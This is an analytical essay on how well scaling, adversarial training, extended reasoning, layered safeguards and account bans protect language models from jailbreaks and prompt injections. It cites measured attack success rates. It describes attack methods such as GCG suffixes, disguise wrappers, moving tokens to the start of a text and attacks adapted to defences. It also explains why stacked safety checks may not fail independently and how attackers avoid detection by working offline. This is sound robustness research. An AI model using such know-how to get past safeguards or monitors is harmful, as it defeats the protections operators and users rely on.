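Developers try to reduce a model's failures by making it larger, training it on attacks, giving it more time to reason or adding separate checks around it. Any of these can lower an attack's success rate without removing the failure region behind it. When the rate falls, the region may have disappeared, or it may have shrunk so that fewer inputs cause failures. It may also have moved, so that old attacks stop working but a new search finds others just as easily, or it may have stayed where it was and become harder to find.

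Rerunning old attacks doesn't show whether a weak region has vanished, shrunk, moved or become harder to find. The retrained KataGo won every game against the original adversary, and its remaining weakness appeared only when researchers trained the adversary further. To learn whether a region has moved or become harder to find, a tester has to repeat the search against the new model and compare the effort with that of the original search. Random sampling can show that a region has shrunk only if the region was large enough to hit before. No set of tests can prove that a region has vanished, because a better search might still find it.

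### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked text classifiers they had built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The six tasks included recognising spam, telling whether a film review was positive and checking whether two passwords matched. The main attack, GCG, uses full access to the model to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the classifier had got right before the attack, so the success rates exclude ordinary mistakes.

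Accuracy on unaltered emails revealed little about how well a spam classifier resisted attack. The smallest and largest classifiers in both families got at least 98% of these emails right, but an attacker using a millionth of the computation needed to pretrain a Pythia model could make its spam classifier get about half of them wrong.

Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the same attack changed almost every right answer from the smallest Pythia model but fewer than 20% of those from the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted attacks on their refusals more reliably, but these models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn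 more from it.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attacker needs. They ran several attacks on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request, and recorded the average computation spent by the time each attack had succeeded on half the requests. The table compares GCG with an attack that wraps each request in one of eight standard disguises.

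| Qwen2.5 model | GCG: trillions of operations | GCG: success within ten steps | Disguises: trillions of operations | Disguises: success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

GCG used 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the model's size rather than from the attack needing more steps. Each step of GCG runs the target model about 130 times, the compute for each run grows in proportion to the model's size, and the largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest.

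GCG's success rate was noticeably lower on the largest model, while the disguises worked almost as well as on smaller models. The disguises also take far less effort, so an attacker who can choose between the two will use them, and the model's larger size offers little protection.

Comparisons between commercial models also show only a weak effect of capability. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI compared models' scores on GPQA with their resistance to attack in a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3). The time AISI's experts needed to break a leading system increased fortyfold, and Davies attributed this mainly to companies' targeted work on safeguards.

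That correlation pools models from companies that invested different amounts in safety, which could hide an effect of capability or create a false one. Models released together probably share more of their training, and within the GPT-5.6 family, attacks succeeded least often against the most capable version. Anthropic found that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against that version, Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the other two. But other differences between models can outweigh capability. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, and 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.

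### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model fail, train the model on them and repeat. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used it to try to eliminate one kind of failure (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). Their filter for a program that continued stories, a classifier with 304 million parameters, had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt.

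Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, at first unaided and later with a tool that suggested words to replace. Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on these passages and on automatic paraphrases of them. The average time to find a new failure then roughly doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

The failures were harder to find after the training, but most of the remaining weaknesses seem to have existed before it. Examples that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions.

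Performance on ordinary text barely changed. In a test with 2,447 injuries, the original classifier missed two and the trained versions missed two or three. All of them kept misses this rare by rejecting about a quarter of harmless continuations. There were too few misses to tell whether the training helped, since a classifier with half the original miss rate would still miss two or more injuries in about a quarter of such tests.

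Redwood Research's later *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described the original announcement as too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher had produced a blatantly violent sentence that the classifier rated 99.9% likely to be harmless. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, and many had reused a few simple tactics. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of these examples. If so, the doubled search times show that the classifier became harder for the same contractors to beat, but not that it became safer against someone who wrote differently.

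Howe and colleagues tested this problem directly. They attacked their classifiers with GCG, trained them on the successful attacks and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought classifiers of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. The researchers then changed the attack:

- Against a weaker method of choosing the added tokens, which the training had not included, models of every size kept much of their protection.
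- When the tokens came nine tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less.
- When the tokens came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, whatever its size.

The training removed the part of the failure region that it covered and some of the surrounding area, and it removed more of that area in larger models. An attacker could still succeed by moving the added tokens to the start of the text. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of computation, but the results were similar across model sizes.

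### Who gains when both sides spend more?

Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's costs with the defender's. For a given model, the computation A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate grew roughly as a power of the computation D that the defender spends on adversarial training:

A = c · Dˢ

In every model compared, s was less than 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled D would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would more than cover the increase.

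Larger models had a higher c, which narrowed the attacker's advantage. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. Their largest model has about 12 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. The comparison also assumes that the attacker runs a separate search for every text, while the defender trains the model once. Reusing a universal attack would spread the compute for one search over many texts, which would favour the attacker.

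More safety training doesn't always make a model more resistant to attacks either. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps. The middle column shows the results of an attack in which another language model rewrote the request after seeing each reply.

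| Training completed | GCG | Rewriting by another model | Standard disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Learning from preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Teaching the model to imitate good answers made it much more resistant, but later training stages undid a large part of the gain. Those stages probably emphasized usefulness more, which could have weakened refusals.

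Safety-specific training had mixed results in another open model, Qwen3 4B. The success rate of rewriting fell from 98% of requests to 75%, but that of GCG rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would get a misleading picture of how the training affected the model's weaknesses.

### Do the newest models resist unfamiliar attacks?

OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defending models. It is rewarded when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting and finishing their original task. In a copy of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

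OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The test scenarios were new to the model, but the attacker was the same one used in training. One type of attack, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on Sol. Despite this improvement, an attacker who can retry may still be able to exploit the weakness.

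Older tests provided even less evidence about unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI noted that the prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.2 came from the same data used to train it, so they couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

The evidence is better for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

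The choice of prompts may exaggerate such gains. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its fixed jailbreak tests, which include cybersecurity, from prompts that attacker models wrote to beat earlier GPT models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made entirely of prompts that beat the old model, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 10% of the time. The new model looks ten times as safe, although it fails on just as many possible prompts, mostly different ones.

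OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker it hadn't used for training. It also tested Astra with other unfamiliar attackers, which could change their approach over several turns of conversation. Astra did better than earlier models against these too. This is good evidence that Astra's weak regions shrank, at least for the kinds of attack OpenAI's own tools can produce.

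An outside test by Gray Swan found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's test, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of 18. Gray Swan's test used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

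If 15 independent attempts break Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, single attempts must succeed at least 0.59% of the time on average, nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's test.

We would expect this result if adversarial training protects a model best against attacks like those it has already seen. But the comparison doesn't prove that Astra is weaker against unfamiliar attacks, because Gray Swan used different scenarios and had selected its attacks. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which should have made the attacks less successful.

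### More time to reason

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on the attacks. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker supplied text meant to make them answer 42. With enough reasoning, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero. In most settings, the same happened when the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

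On harmful requests, by contrast, an automated attacker with up to 25 attempts usually succeeded after only a few, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the model, because the attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request and the model then gave information that its rules may have allowed. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule only when it is clear what the rule forbids.

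Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level (a success rate of about 9%), about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest (about 4%). Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that more reasoning made weak inputs rarer or harder to trigger without eliminating them.

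An attacker may also be able to interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and fail more, though o1-preview was much less affected. Operators can watch for unusually short reasoning, which makes this attack easier to notice. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning consistently made models easier to attack if the attacker could see the reasoning.

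The benefit of extra reasoning also seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attacked input resembles its training data. Reasoning may therefore extend the protection from adversarial training but do little for a model without such training.

Extended reasoning can make the same model more or less vulnerable to prompt injection, depending on the task. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, turning it on lowered the success rate of injections from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing.

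### Adding another layer

Operators can also put other checks around a model. If the model and a separate check each miss 1% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that both miss only 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The correct calculation is

share that both miss = share that the model misses × share of those that the check also misses

The last term is 1% only if the two layers fail independently. Suppose that 1% of attacks are well disguised and get past each layer 90% of the time, while the rest get past each layer 0.1% of the time. Each layer then misses about 1% of all attacks, but about 0.81% of attacks get past both, which is 81 times as many as if the layers failed independently. This happens because some inputs are hard for both layers, the same cause that Eckhardt and Lee identified in separately written programs. An attacker who can write well-disguised attacks will get past both layers 81%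 of the time.

Anthropic adds two kinds of safeguard against prompt injection. Probes flag anything in the material a model reads that looks like a hidden instruction. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier also blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic writes in the system card for Opus 5 that these layers fail independently because one checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. An attack has to get past both, but that doesn't make their failures independent, because a hidden instruction could look like an ordinary part of the task and ask for an action that also looks ordinary.

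The table shows what the safeguards achieved for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on.

| Test | Safeguard | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probes | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Probes | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | Auto mode | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |

In coding, the probes cut successful attacks by about two thirds and shrank the weak region from 13 scenarios to four. In those four, about 1.8% of attempts still succeeded, much the same as the 1.7% in the original 13. In computer use, the success rate in the one vulnerable scenario fell from 7.5% to about 3.5%, so an attacker would need about 20 attempts instead of nine for an even chance of success.

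These figures don't directly show whether the probes and the model fail independently. To show that, Anthropic would also have to report how often the probes miss attacks that the model resists. But the results for other models provide an indirect test. If the probes' misses were unrelated to the model's failures, the probes would miss about the same share of successful attacks whichever model they protected.

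In the coding test with reasoning on, probes cut the attack success rate by 68% to 71% for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. For Mythos 5, the rate fell by only 9%, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11. If probes had cut the success rate for Mythos 5 by 70%, about 11 attempts would have succeeded instead of about 33.

The attacks that beat Mythos 5 may also have been hard for the probes to recognise. But attempts in the same scenario can be near copies of each other, so 33 successes are weaker evidence than 33 independent ones. The result is a reason to doubt that the layers fail independently, but not proof that they don't.

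Earlier safeguards sometimes added little protection. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 7.6% with the original safeguards, so about 95% of the attacks that got past the model would also have got past the safeguards. Improved safeguards cut the rate to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the three rates were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%. The original safeguards may have missed the same attacks as the models, or they may have missed most attacks of every kind.

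Auto mode did far better in the browser tests. Across the four models Anthropic tested, about 1,150 attempts succeeded without safeguards and only two succeeded with auto mode on, both against Opus 4.8. None succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on, but only about 48 had succeeded against it without safeguards, so by the 3/n rule auto mode could still let through up to about 6% of such attacks. The true limit may be higher because those 48 attempts came from only 11 scenarios.

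Anthropic describes attackers who learned from the model's responses, but doesn't mention any who practised against auto mode. Such practice could matter a great deal. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 12 published defences that had shown almost no failures in their original tests. When attacks were adapted to those defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Making the search riskier

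An adaptive attacker usually has to make many attempts, which gives an operator a chance to notice. OpenAI looks for signs of abuse across conversations and refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. These measures can make a weak region harder to find, but they don't remove it.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

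p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. An attacker who kept opening new accounts would need about six on average, and the operator would have five bans to investigate. Without bans, anyone who kept trying would eventually succeed with a single account. The calculation assumes that the attacker searches on the operator's system. Someone who develops an attack on a downloaded model can make thousands of attempts unnoticed, and needs an account only to use the one that works.
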